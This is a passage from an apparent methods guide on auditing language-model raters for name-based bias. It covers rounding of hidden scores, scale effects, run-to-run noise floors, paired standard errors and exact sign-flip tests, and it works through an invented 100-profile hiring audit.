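When the narrow distribution centres on 4.0, almost 99% of the ratings are fours, because the boundaries at 3.5 and 4.5 are both two and a half standard deviations away. A shift of 0.05 moves very few scores across either boundary. When the distribution centres on 3.5, half the scores are already above that boundary, and the same shift raises the share to almost 60%. The visible gap is about ten times larger than at 4.0, although the model's preference is the same in both cases.

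With a standard deviation of 0.5, some hidden scores are always close to a boundary between ratings, so the visible gap is almost as large as the hidden shift. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the visible gap is slightly smaller because the scale has ends. A hidden score of 5.6 already gets a 5, so raising it doesn't change the rating.

Mathematical work on rounding supports both points. *Non-asymptotic moment bounds for random variables rounded to non-uniformly spaced sets* (2020) shows that shifting the rounding grid can drastically change the error that rounding adds to a mean, even if the grid's spacing stays the same. *Sample variance of rounded variables* (2021) covers data spread widely enough that rounding errors behave like independent noise. That noise has a standard deviation of about 0.29 of a step. In the invented audit, rounding raises the standard deviation of the ratings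 only slightly, from about 1.03 to 1.07.

Rounding therefore poses little risk to the invented audit's results, because its applicants range from very weak to very strong. The risk is greater in an audit with few profiles. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 hiring profiles, and if each profile's hidden score barely varies, the size of the gap depends on how many of the 12 are near a rounding boundary.

Under this model, if every hidden score rose by exactly 0.05, about five ratings in 100 would go up and none would go down. In the invented audit, five ratings went down, so either the name has different effects on different profiles or the answers vary between runs.

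There is some evidence that models have something like a hidden score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two models rate news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They also trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict expert ratings from the numbers inside each network just before it produced its rating. The probes' predictions agreed with the experts better than the models' ratings did in seven of eight cases. For Gemma 3's coherence ratings, agreement with the experts was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for the probe, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

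This supports the idea that the whole number leaves information out, but rounding can't be the only reason. On fluency, both models' ratings disagreed with the experts' more than chance would produce, and rounding a good hidden score wouldn't cause that. Haldar and colleagues suggest that their instructions contributed to the disagreement, because the instructions penalised formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case. The probes also had the advantage of being trained on expert ratings. When the researchers applied similar training to the models' own scores, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

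### How models use the numbers they are given

The hidden-score picture assumes that the boundaries between ratings are evenly spaced and that the model uses the whole scale, but real models often don't meet either assumption. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had models grade Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. On the 15 essays used to compare graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5. If a name audit produced ratings like these, a mean gap of 0.05 would amount to one or two applicants per 100 moving by four points.

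Other models give mostly middle scores or avoid the top of the scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 36.3% of the human graders' combined essay scores were 4 or 5, but none of five model judges gave more than 9.3% of its scores at those levels on any trait. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that GPT-5 did use the top score of 5, but gave it to 26 clinical drawings whose correct score was 4 and to only 22 whose correct score was 5.

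A narrow band of ratings makes the position of the boundaries more important, as the table above shows, and makes models hard to compare. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that one model may use all five values of a scale while another effectively uses three. If a model gives only threes and fours, the gap between two names' mean ratings equals the gap in their shares of fours. Counting how often each model gives each rating before comparing averages shows how much of the scale it uses.

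The numbers printed on the scale matter too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, asked GPT-5-mini to grade the same answers on 13 different scales and converted every score to a range from 0 to 100. Compared with a scale from 0 to 5, 14.2% of the scores changed by more than 10 points, which is equivalent to 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of those changes may be run-to-run variation. But the model also had favourite numbers:

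| Scale | Most common score | Share of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% |

On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the model usually gave 7.0, a round number just below the top. That converts to 80 out of 100, while a 5 on the ordinary scale converts to 100. A name audit is unlikely to use such an odd range, but the preference for certain numbers could affect ordinary scales too. Telling the model to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer helped. For one set of mathematics problems, this instruction cut the share of large changes on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale from 64.8% to 3.2%.

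More conventional scales produce smaller shifts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate sentences on four scales and converted the results to a range from 1 to 7. Changing only the scale moved a model's average by 0.06 points for sentiment and 0.19 for toxicity, and by as much as 0.93. Most of the toxicity effect came from a scale running from −3 to 3, probably because models treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between mild and severe. Without that scale, the average shift for toxicity was 0.07, or about 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is the same size as the gap in the invented audit.

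A shift that affects everyone equally cancels out when an auditor subtracts one group's mean from the other's. Comparing groups, or audits, can mislead when their ratings came from different scales. None of these studies varied the applicants' names, so they don't show whether a gap between groups would grow or shrink on another scale.

The kind of task also matters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models rate the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and measured how well each model agreed with itself across the three scales, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Average agreement was about 0.95 for judging whether text was toxic but only 0.74 for judging the quality of open-ended answers. Rating a job application is probably closer to the second task. However, the models answered with some randomness, which would lower these figures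 even if the scale had no effect.

### Ways to see differences smaller than one point

The easiest remedy is to publish how many ones, twos, threes, fours and fives each group received, along with how many paired ratings rose and how many fell. This requires no assumption about hidden scores or the distance between ratings. However, it doesn't recover the detail lost by rating in whole numbers, and each share is a separate estimate with its own uncertainty.

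Where a model's provider makes them available, token probabilities can recover some of that detail. Before a language model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "1" to "5". Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding up the results gives an expected score. Suppose the probabilities for one profile are:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely rating | Expected score |
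|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated name | 30% | 60% | 10% | 4 | 3.80 |
| Black-associated name | 27% | 61% | 12% | 4 | 3.85 |

A system that always outputs the most likely rating gives both names a 4, which hides the difference. *TrustJudge* (2025) notes more generally that many different sets of probabilities have the same most likely score.

The decimals in an expected score carry information about which response people prefer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how well models identify the preferred response in a pair, and expected scores beat most likely scores in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 9, its most likely scores were tied in 17% of pairs from one benchmark. In those pairs, the expected score pointed to the preferred response 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.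 Accuracy was 84.0% with most likely scores and 88.0% with expected scores, but only 85.2% when the expected scores were rounded to whole numbers.

Expected scores have two drawbacks for an audit. First, the model usually has to give its rating without reasoning beforehand. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that if the model does reason first, the auditor must instead collect many answers and count them. Reasoning also tends to concentrate the probabilities on one rating. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it reduced the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities from about 10% of the scale's length to 4%, which brought the expected score closer to a whole number. Second, an expected score may not match what applicants experience. If an employer's system picks ratings at random according to their probabilities, the expected score is the average rating over many runs. If the system always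 picks the most likely rating, both applicants in the example get a 4, and the 0.05 difference in their expected scores affects neither of them.

A finer scale helps only if the model uses the extra numbers. When Wang and colleagues replaced a scale from 1 to 9 with one from 1 to 99, ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose from 17% to 20%. For the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B, ties fell from 35% to 24%, which is still high for a scale with 99 values.

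The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that models' ratings were closer to human ratings on scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than on the two seven-point scales, with an average bias of 0.08 points instead of 0.15. Li and colleagues found the best agreement with people on the scale from 0 to 5 (0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805). These results conflict less than they appear to, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, which made even their scale from 0 to 5 fine-grained, and problems with the scale from −3 to 3 account for part of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's result. An auditor who wants to know how a five-point hiring tool behaves still has to test it on five points, and can use a finer scale only as a supplement.

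Ordinal regression leaves the prompt alone and changes the analysis. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, explain how it works. Like the rounding model, it assumes a hidden score, but it estimates the boundaries from the data instead of fixing them at 1.5, 2.5 and so on:

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \beta x)$$

Here *τₖ* is the boundary between ratings *k* and *k* + 1, *x* is 0 for White-associated names and 1 for Black-associated names, and *β* is the shift in the hidden score. In the invented audit, 5% of the White-associated ratings are ones, and 5% of a standard normal distribution lies below −1.64, so the first boundary is at about −1.64. The other three are at about −0.84, 0 and 1.04. The shift that best fits the Black-associated ratings is about 0.05 standard deviations of the hidden score.

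Ordinal regression requires three assumptions: that a hidden score exists and has a known shape, that it varies equally in both groups, and that the name moves it by the same amount everywhere on the scale. In the invented data, the four shares rose by 0, 1, 3 and 1 percentage points. Because of the third assumption, ordinal regression replaces these with roughly 0.5, 1.4, 2.0 and 1.2, spreading out a gap that was concentrated at the step from 3 to 4. If that step decides who gets an interview, the regression understates the difference that matters most. Syiem and Velloso describe extensions that relax the second and third assumptions but require estimating more quantities.

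The simple version also treats all ratings as independent, but ratings of the same profile under different names are not. A mixed model fixes this by adding a term for each profile, but it then measures the shift against the variation that remains within profiles, so the size of the shift is not comparable with the 0.05 above. To express the shift in points on the five-point scale, the auditor can calculate the average rating that the fitted model implies for each group, as *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) does for ratings of model behaviour.

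### Is it legitimate to average ratings?

Some statisticians would object to the mean gap itself because, although a 4 is higher than a 3, the distance from 3 to 4 may not equal the distance from 4 to 5. A model might give fours readily but fives only to exceptional applicants. Syiem and Velloso point out that the labels 1 to 5 could just as well be A to E, or 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41. With that last set, the gap in the invented audit would be 0.57 instead of 0.05.

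Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, show that averaging ordinal ratings can create false alarms, miss real effects and even reverse the order of two groups. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that more data can't correct the error. Treating the ratings as unordered categories isn't a solution either, because it discards the ranking, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes.

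But by the share identity, the mean gap is the net number of one-step moves per rating, whether or not the steps are equally valuable. The identity also shows when unequal steps could change the conclusion, because the gap then becomes a weighted sum of the gaps in the four shares. In the invented audit those gaps are 0, +1, +3 and +1. None is negative, so no set of increasing labels can give the Black-associated names a lower mean.

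Suppose instead that the share of applicants rated 4 or more rises by 8 percentage points while the share rated 5 falls by 3. The mean gap is again +0.05. But if the step from 4 to 5 is worth three times as much as the step from 3 to 4, the weighted gap is 8 − 9 = −1, and the direction reverses. When the shares move in opposite directions like this, the auditor can't summarise the result in one number without deciding how much each step is worth.

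In many datasets, ordinal regression leads to much the same conclusions as models based on averages. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study in which people rated video captions from 1 to 7, checked its averages-based models against ordinal regression and argues that the two should give similar results when ratings are not lopsided and few are at the ends of the scale. Syiem and Velloso offer a counterexample from a study of training in virtual reality. The original analysis of averages found no significant differences in workload, while ordinal regression found two, in physical demand and stress. But they tested nine aspects of workload with three comparisons each, and 27 comparisons would produce one or two significant results by chance.

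An auditor can tell which situation applies by looking at the distribution of ratings. Only 5% of the invented ratings are ones and only 15% are fives, so an average is a reasonable summary. When a model gives the top score to 79% of answers, as GPT-5-mini did on the scale from 0 to 5, most of the ratings cannot go any higher, so the auditor should run an ordinal regression alongside the averages.

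## Measuring how much ratings vary when nothing changes

In the invented audit, 15 of the 100 profiles got a different rating when the name changed. Some of those ratings might have changed anyway, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. To find out how often that happens, the auditor has to resend the prompts unchanged.

### Why identical prompts get different ratings

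The main cause is deliberate. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the formula:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Here *yᵢ* is the model's raw score for token *i* and *T* is the temperature. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives an applicant a 4 with probability 60% and a 3 with probability 40%. Two runs will then disagree 48% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and two runs disagree 43% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the applicant should always get a 4.

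In practice, temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each step rounds back to 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. On a shared server, the order can change between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers process requests from several users together in batches, and that the result for one request can depend on the other requests in its batch. The auditor's prompt may land in a different batch each time.

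At temperature 0, these tiny differences change a rating only when two ratings are almost tied, say at 50.01% and 49.99%. At higher temperatures, they shift the probability of each rating. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect was negligible for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so it most affects applicants on the border between two ratings.

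Servers may also store the calculations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this caching with requests sent one at a time, which rules out any effect from other users. Reusing the calculations changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, which can change the answer. The prompts in a name audit often begin with the same instructions, so the first may run without stored calculations and the rest with them.

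Providers could remove the batching effect, but doing so can slow their servers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which making one of 11 simultaneous requests reproducible cut the server's total output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) describes a method that is 15% to 324% faster than the earlier approach, so reproducible answers may become more common. Until then, an auditor should assume that a hosted model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same.

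### When the model itself changes

A provider can also replace or adjust a model without changing the name customers use to call it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen's scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations from version 3.5 to 3.6. Gemma's scores fell by a similar amount on 48 test proposals, but on a larger set the shift was only 0.11 standard deviations, and its interval included zero. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score.

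In the invented audit, where ratings have a standard deviation of 1.07, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations would be about 0.32 points, or six times the gap of 0.05. If the auditor collected all the ratings for White-associated names before an update that caused this shift and all the ratings for Black-associated names after it, the update would look like a large racial bias. Mixing the names in random order prevents this because the update then affects both groups about equally.

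Zhang and Yang studied announced replacements, and an unannounced change could be much smaller. But they caution that even a dated version of a hosted model may not keep the same weights. An auditor should therefore record when each rating was made and measure run-to-run variation again whenever the model may have changed.

### How to measure the noise floor

The noise floor is the flip rate between repeated runs of an unchanged prompt. For a yes-or-no decision, suppose the auditor runs a prompt *R* times and gets *k* yeses. The share of pairs of runs that disagree is

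$$\text{noise floor} = \frac{k(R-k)}{R(R-1)/2}$$

If ten runs on a profile give seven yeses and three noes, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, or 47%. For ratings from 1 to 5, the auditor counts the pairs with different ratings. Ten runs that give six fours, three threes and a five contain 27 such pairs, or 60%. The audit's noise floor is the average of this percentage over all profiles.

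Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, recommend a procedure that, applied to a name audit, has four steps:

1. Run every profile several times under each name, in separate conversations, with the names in random order. Change nothing between runs of the same prompt.
2. Calculate the noise floor separately for each type of decision.
3. Report the flip rate between names beside the noise floor for both names, and test whether the changes favour one group.
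4. Use the same settings as the system under audit, and report them.

The fourth step rules out auditing at temperature 0 if an employer's tool runs at temperature 1, because that would test a different system. Suppose the model chooses between a 3 and a 4. At temperature 0, it always gives the more likely rating, so a name that raises the probability of a 4 from 48% to 52% would change the rating every time, while a larger rise from 60% to 70% would never change it.

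### How often models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured noise floors for medical decisions. They wrote 16 short, invented patient cases and had a model take each patient through triage, tests, reassessment, prescribing and documentation. They recorded six yes-or-no decisions per case, such as whether to admit the patient. The prompts stated the patient's race, sex and insurance directly instead of implying them with a name, but the description stayed the same for this measurement.

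Their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, handled every case ten times. Ten runs give 45 pairs, and with 16 cases and six decisions there were 4,320 comparisons. The model's decisions differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%. Five other models had noise floors from 2.5% to 23.7%:

| Model | Noise floor | 95% interval | Least stable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0.4% to 5.5% | Caution about controlled drugs |
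| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | 3.7% to 9.6% | Caution about controlled drugs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 5.6% to 11.7% | Caution about controlled drugs |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 6.8% to 12.6% | Whether the case is urgent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 18.1% to 24.8% | Whether the case is urgent |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 19.4% to 28.4% | Referral |

Size doesn't explain the differences, since the two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, are at opposite ends of the range. Each model ran at its default settings, which differed between models, so the differences in the table may reflect the settings as well as the models. The researchers could neither set nor record the temperature for the two Claude models.

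The average also hides large differences between decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer about intensive care in 2.2% of comparisons and its answer about controlled drugs in 17.9%. The prompt gave no criteria for the controlled drugs decision, so the model may have interpreted the question differently from run to run. An auditor who finds a high noise floor should check whether the prompt defines what a 3 or a 4 means before attributing it to chance.

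Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 got the same answer in all ten runs and 21 varied. A small sample can therefore miss or overcount the combinations that vary. An earlier attempt with only four vignettes gave a noise floor of 13.6%, and two of the six decisions seemed never to change.

In a pilot study with four vignettes, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. Rerunning the original description changed 5 of 24. Without that rerun, the 6 changes might have suggested discrimination. The researchers later discovered that they had reworded one of the original prompts, which affected both counts, so the figures are not reliable evidence about race.

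### What temperature 0 and majority voting remove

Bellibatlu and colleagues then ran their four local models five more times at temperature 0, all on the same laptop. Three of the models gave the same answers every time, and Phi-3 Mini's noise floor fell from 23.8% to 2.7%. They also tested a hosted model, gpt-oss-20b, whose noise floor dropped from 10.0% at temperature 1 to 2.4% at temperature 0. The provider reported 48 different system identifiers across 400 requests, which suggests that the setup behind the service changed between requests.

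Running each prompt several times and keeping the most common answer also reduces noise. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the noise floor fell from 8.7% with single answers to 6.3% with a majority of three and 5.3% with a majority of five. The reduction from one answer to five is 39%, with an interval from 18% to 64%. Voting quickly stabilizes a decision that the model makes 95% of the time, but barely helps with one that it makes 50% of the time.

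Majority voting also distorts the effect of a name. If a name raises the probability of a yes from 50% to 55%, a majority vote over five runs raises it from 50% to 59%. If the name raises it from 10% to 15%, the vote raises it only from 0.9% to 2.7%. An auditor who wants the mean gap for a tool that gives single answers should average the runs, because averaging leaves the expected gap unchanged.

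### Why a flip rate inside the noise floor does not prove fairness

Bellibatlu and colleagues show mathematically why a name can have an effect even if changing it produces no more flips than rerunning the prompt.

Let *p* be the probability of a yes under the first name and *q* the probability under the second. Two runs under the first name disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs under the second disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of these two noise floors is

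$$p(1-p) + q(1-q) = p + q - p^2 - q^2$$

One run under each name gives different answers if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq$$

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*, so

$$\text{expected flip rate} = \text{average noise floor} + (q-p)^2$$

The name adds only the square of its effect to the flip rate, so small effects barely change it. If a name raises an applicant's chance of an interview from 50% to 60%, the average noise floor is 49% and the expected flip rate is 50%, just one percentage point higher.

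The comparison is even less reliable if the auditor measures the noise floor under only one name. Suppose the chance of a yes is 80% under the first name and 90% under the second. The noise floor under the first name is 32%, but the expected flip rate between names is 26%. Changing the name therefore produces fewer flips than rerunning the original prompt, even though the name has a substantial effect.

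With five ratings, the same algebra gives an excess over the average noise floor of half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the earlier example of a profile with expected scores of 3.80 and 3.85 under the two names, the average noise floor is 54.03% and the expected flip rate is 54.10%, a difference too small for any realistic audit to detect.

The direction of the changes is much more informative. In the invented audit, ten ratings rose and five fell. If the names had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so the auditor can use a statistical test to check whether a ten-to-five split is too uneven to be explained by chance. One run per name is enough for this test if there are many profiles. The test can miss a bias that helps some applicants and hurts others equally, and to find that, the auditor needs to run individual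 profiles repeatedly.

### Flip rates above the noise floor

Some audits do find more flips than reruns would produce. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested models that grade customer-service calls. They gave 18 models 3,000 real transcripts and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee greeted the customer. Then they changed one of 13 characteristics, including the employee's gender, ethnicity and past performance, and counted how many answers changed. They also reran the original transcripts:

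| Model | Flip rate after a change | Flip rate between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.57% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku have nearly the same flip rate, but reruns alone account for most of DeepSeek-R1's rate and none of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Without the second column, the two models would look equally sensitive to the changes.

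Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that the flips are systematic and represent fairness violations. The evidence that they are systematic is convincing for the two Claude models, but the data don't fully support calling them fairness violations. The flip rates in the table are averages over all 13 characteristics, and the largest effect, 16.4% across models, came from adding notes about the employee's earlier performance. Changing only a name to suggest another ethnicity flipped 6.0% of answers on average. A flip rate also ignores direction, so it would be the same if half the changes helped each group.

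Reruns do not show how much a model reacts to harmless changes in the text, so placebo comparisons are also needed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore included prompts that changed an irrelevant detail, such as eye colour, and others with an invented nationality. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, a study of stereotypes across languages, measured a different kind of noise floor by rewording the English test sentences without changing their meaning. A name audit can do something similar by swapping several names within each group, then comparing the resulting flips with those between groups.

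Kumar also points out that the absolute gap is above zero even when nothing has changed, because chance pushes the average up or down and the absolute value removes the sign. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average absolute gap is about 0.8 standard errors. In the invented audit, where the standard error is 0.039, an auditor who reports only absolute gaps would find an average gap of 0.031 even if the names had no effect, and could avoid this by keeping the sign.

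### When to buy runs and when to buy profiles

Repeated runs also make the mean gap more precise, but only up to a point. How much they help depends on how much the true effect of the name varies from profile to profile (the pair standard deviation) and how much the ratings of an identical prompt vary (the run standard deviation).

Suppose the auditor rates each profile *R* times under each name and averages the results. Averaging divides the run variance, which is the square of the run standard deviation, by *R*. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, so run-to-run variation contributes 2 × run variance / *R* to each profile's difference. The pair variance comes on top of that, and averaging over *N* independent profiles divides the total by *N*:

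$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{pair variance} + 2 \times \text{run variance}/R}{N}}$$

With one run per name, an auditor cannot separate run-to-run variation from real differences between profiles. The paired differences in the invented audit have a standard deviation of 0.39, which gives the standard error of 0.039. Ten runs per name would reduce the standard error to 0.012 if all of that spread came from run-to-run variation, but would not reduce it at all if the spread came entirely from real differences between profiles.

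Now suppose the auditor gives the same 100 profiles to a less stable model, with a pair standard deviation of 0.3 and a run standard deviation of 0.4. A model that rates an applicant 4 in 80% of runs and 3 in the other 20% varies by this much, and its noise floor is 32%. The standard error depends on how the auditor spends the budget:

| Profiles | Runs per name | Total ratings | Standard error |
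|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.035 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.030 |
| 400 | 4 | 3,200 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.020 |

With 100 profiles, the standard error cannot fall below 0.030, so a measured gap of 0.05 would be at most 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of about two. With 400 profiles and four runs, the same gap would be 2.4 standard errors from zero.

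The second and last rows use the same number of ratings, but 1,000 profiles with one run each give a much smaller standard error than 100 profiles with ten. Adding profiles averages out variation both between profiles and between runs, while repeating the same profiles averages out only the variation between runs. If preparing new profiles takes no extra effort, the auditor should add profiles and run each one once.

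Runs become worthwhile when profiles are scarce or expensive. If preparing a profile costs *c* times as much as collecting one pair of ratings, the standard error for a given budget is smallest when

$$R = \sqrt{c \times \frac{2 \times \text{run variance}}{\text{pair variance}}}$$

For the less stable model, this gives about four runs if a profile takes as much effort as four pairs of ratings, and 19 if it takes as much as 100 pairs. A very stable model needs fewer runs, but *R* can't go below 1.

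The auditor may care only about a fixed set of people, such as the 100 applicants for one job. Differences between profiles are then part of the result instead of a source of error, and the pair variance drops out of the formula. The standard error would be 0.057 with one run and 0.018 with ten, and would keep shrinking with more runs. But the result would apply only to those 100 applicants.

An auditor who doesn't know the two standard deviations can estimate them by running a few dozen profiles several times under each name. These runs also measure the noise floor, and the auditor can spend the rest of the budget on new profiles.

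## Testing whether the shift is larger than chance

The 0.05 gap in the invented audit is 1.3 standard errors from zero, so chance could easily have produced it. But this conclusion depends on the standard error, which can be very different for the same ratings depending on which of them the auditor assumes are independent.

### One difference per profile

A sound test reduces each profile to a single number:

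1. In each run, subtract the profile's rating under the White-associated name from its rating under the Black-associated name.
2. Average these differences over all the runs of that profile, and over all the names if each group has several.
3. Average the results over all profiles to get the mean gap. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of profiles to get the standard error.
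4. Divide the mean gap by the standard error. A result beyond about 2 or −2 is significant at the usual 5% level.

An auditor who skips the subtraction and simply compares two group averages needs a different formula:

$$\text{unpaired standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{s_W^2 + s_B^2}{N}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings under each set of names. This formula treats the difference between strong and weak applicants as noise, although the same applicants appear on both sides. The cost is large, both in the invented audit and for the less stable model from the discussion of repeated runs, whose paired differences vary more:

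| 100 profiles, one run per name | Standard deviation of ratings | Unpaired standard error | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented audit | 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.039 |
| Less stable model | 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.064 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing scores whenever two models answer the same questions. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. In a name audit the correlation is usually much higher, because most profiles get the same rating under both names. In the invented audit it is about 0.94, so pairing removes 94% of the variance, the same reduction as using 15 times more profiles.

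Even with pairing, 100 profiles are too few to distinguish a gap of 0.05 from chance for the less stable model. With one run per name, the 95% interval is −0.08 to +0.18. With 400 profiles and four runs per name, it is +0.01 to +0.09. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging over runs together make it possible to detect differences several times smaller than without them.

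Some providers let the auditor set a seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, so the same seed can be used for both names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* paired its answers this way. Answers under two identities differed slightly less often with the same seed than with different seeds (a median ratio of 0.89), but half of the 22 model configurations that accepted a seed showed no benefit. The four steps above work with or without seeds.

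### Why every call is not independent evidence

Suppose the auditor has the less stable model rate 100 profiles ten times under each name. That produces 1,000 paired differences, and it is tempting to divide by the square root of 1,000:

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 differences treated as independent | 0.020 | +0.01 to +0.09 |
| 100 profile averages | 0.035 | −0.02 to +0.12 |

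The first calculation makes an inconclusive result look significant. Ten runs of one profile show how the model treats that profile, but not how it would treat another applicant. If the true gap were zero, an auditor using this calculation would still report a significant gap about 26% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The first method understates the standard error more as the number of runs increases. With 1,000 runs per name, it gives a standard error of 0.002, while the correct one cannot fall below 0.030.

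Miller measured the same error in tests of model ability. One of them, MGSM, repeats each math problem in several languages, much as a name audit repeats each profile under several names. Grouping the translations of each problem made the standard error 1.9 times larger. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage made it three times larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found standard errors 40% to 60% too small in typical language model evaluations, compared with 42% in the table above.

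A name audit can reuse the same professions, names and templates across many comparisons. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) tested a search model that scores how well a short professional profile matches a question such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" Combining 33 professions, 120 pairs of names and 14 templates gave 55,440 name swaps, but Kong warns that these are not independent samples.

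Kong measured how much changing the name affected the part of the score that came from each word in the question. On average, function words such as "who" and "is" responded 1.44 times as strongly as the content words, which were "experienced" and the name of the profession. The uncertainty depended on what Kong treated as the independent unit:

| Independent unit | Number of units | 95% interval |
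|---|---|---|
| Combination of name pair and profession | 3,960 | 1.42 to 1.47 |
| Name pair | 120 | 1.37 to 1.52 |
| Template | 14 | 1.28 to 1.61 |

Every row uses the same data, but the last interval is more than six times as wide as the first. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about new templates has only 14 independent examples, however many names the auditor puts in each one. In a smaller experiment, Kong compared real names with invented strings. The difference was significant when Kong counted every test separately, but not when Kong grouped the tests by swap pair, question or template.

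### Exact tests for small audits

The two-standard-error rule assumes that the average difference follows a bell curve, an unreliable assumption with few profiles. A sign-flip test avoids it. If the names have no effect, each profile's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The auditor therefore flips the signs in every combination and counts how many combinations give an average at least as far from zero as the real one.

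With six profiles there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Even if all six profiles favour the same group, the real result and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/64 = 0.031. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* originally used six cases to compare seven patient identities with White men, and its correction for seven comparisons required at least one p-value below about 0.007. Six cases cannot produce a p-value that low, so the paper's conclusions rest mainly on a second set of 50 cases. A significant result would have been possible with nine cases, but not with more runs of the same six.

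In the invented audit, ten ratings rose, five fell and 85 did not change, so only 15 differences have a sign to flip. A split at least as uneven as ten to five occurs by chance 30% of the time. The earlier p-value of 0.20 came from a bell-curve approximation, which is rough when so few ratings change. The result would be significant only if at least 12 of the 15 changes went the same way.

An auditor with 50 profiles can't try every combination, so the computer draws a random sample. The sample has to be large. With 10,000 random combinations, one corrected p-value in the pain audit changed from 0.064 to 0.044 between two analyses of the same data, crossing the significance threshold. The researchers then switched to 200,000 combinations.

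### Names as a sample

An auditor who uses five Black-associated names usually wants to draw a conclusion about Black-associated names in general. The names are then a sample, just as the profiles are, and five is a small one. If names within a group typically differ by 0.05 points, the earlier formula for name quirks gives five names per group a standard error of

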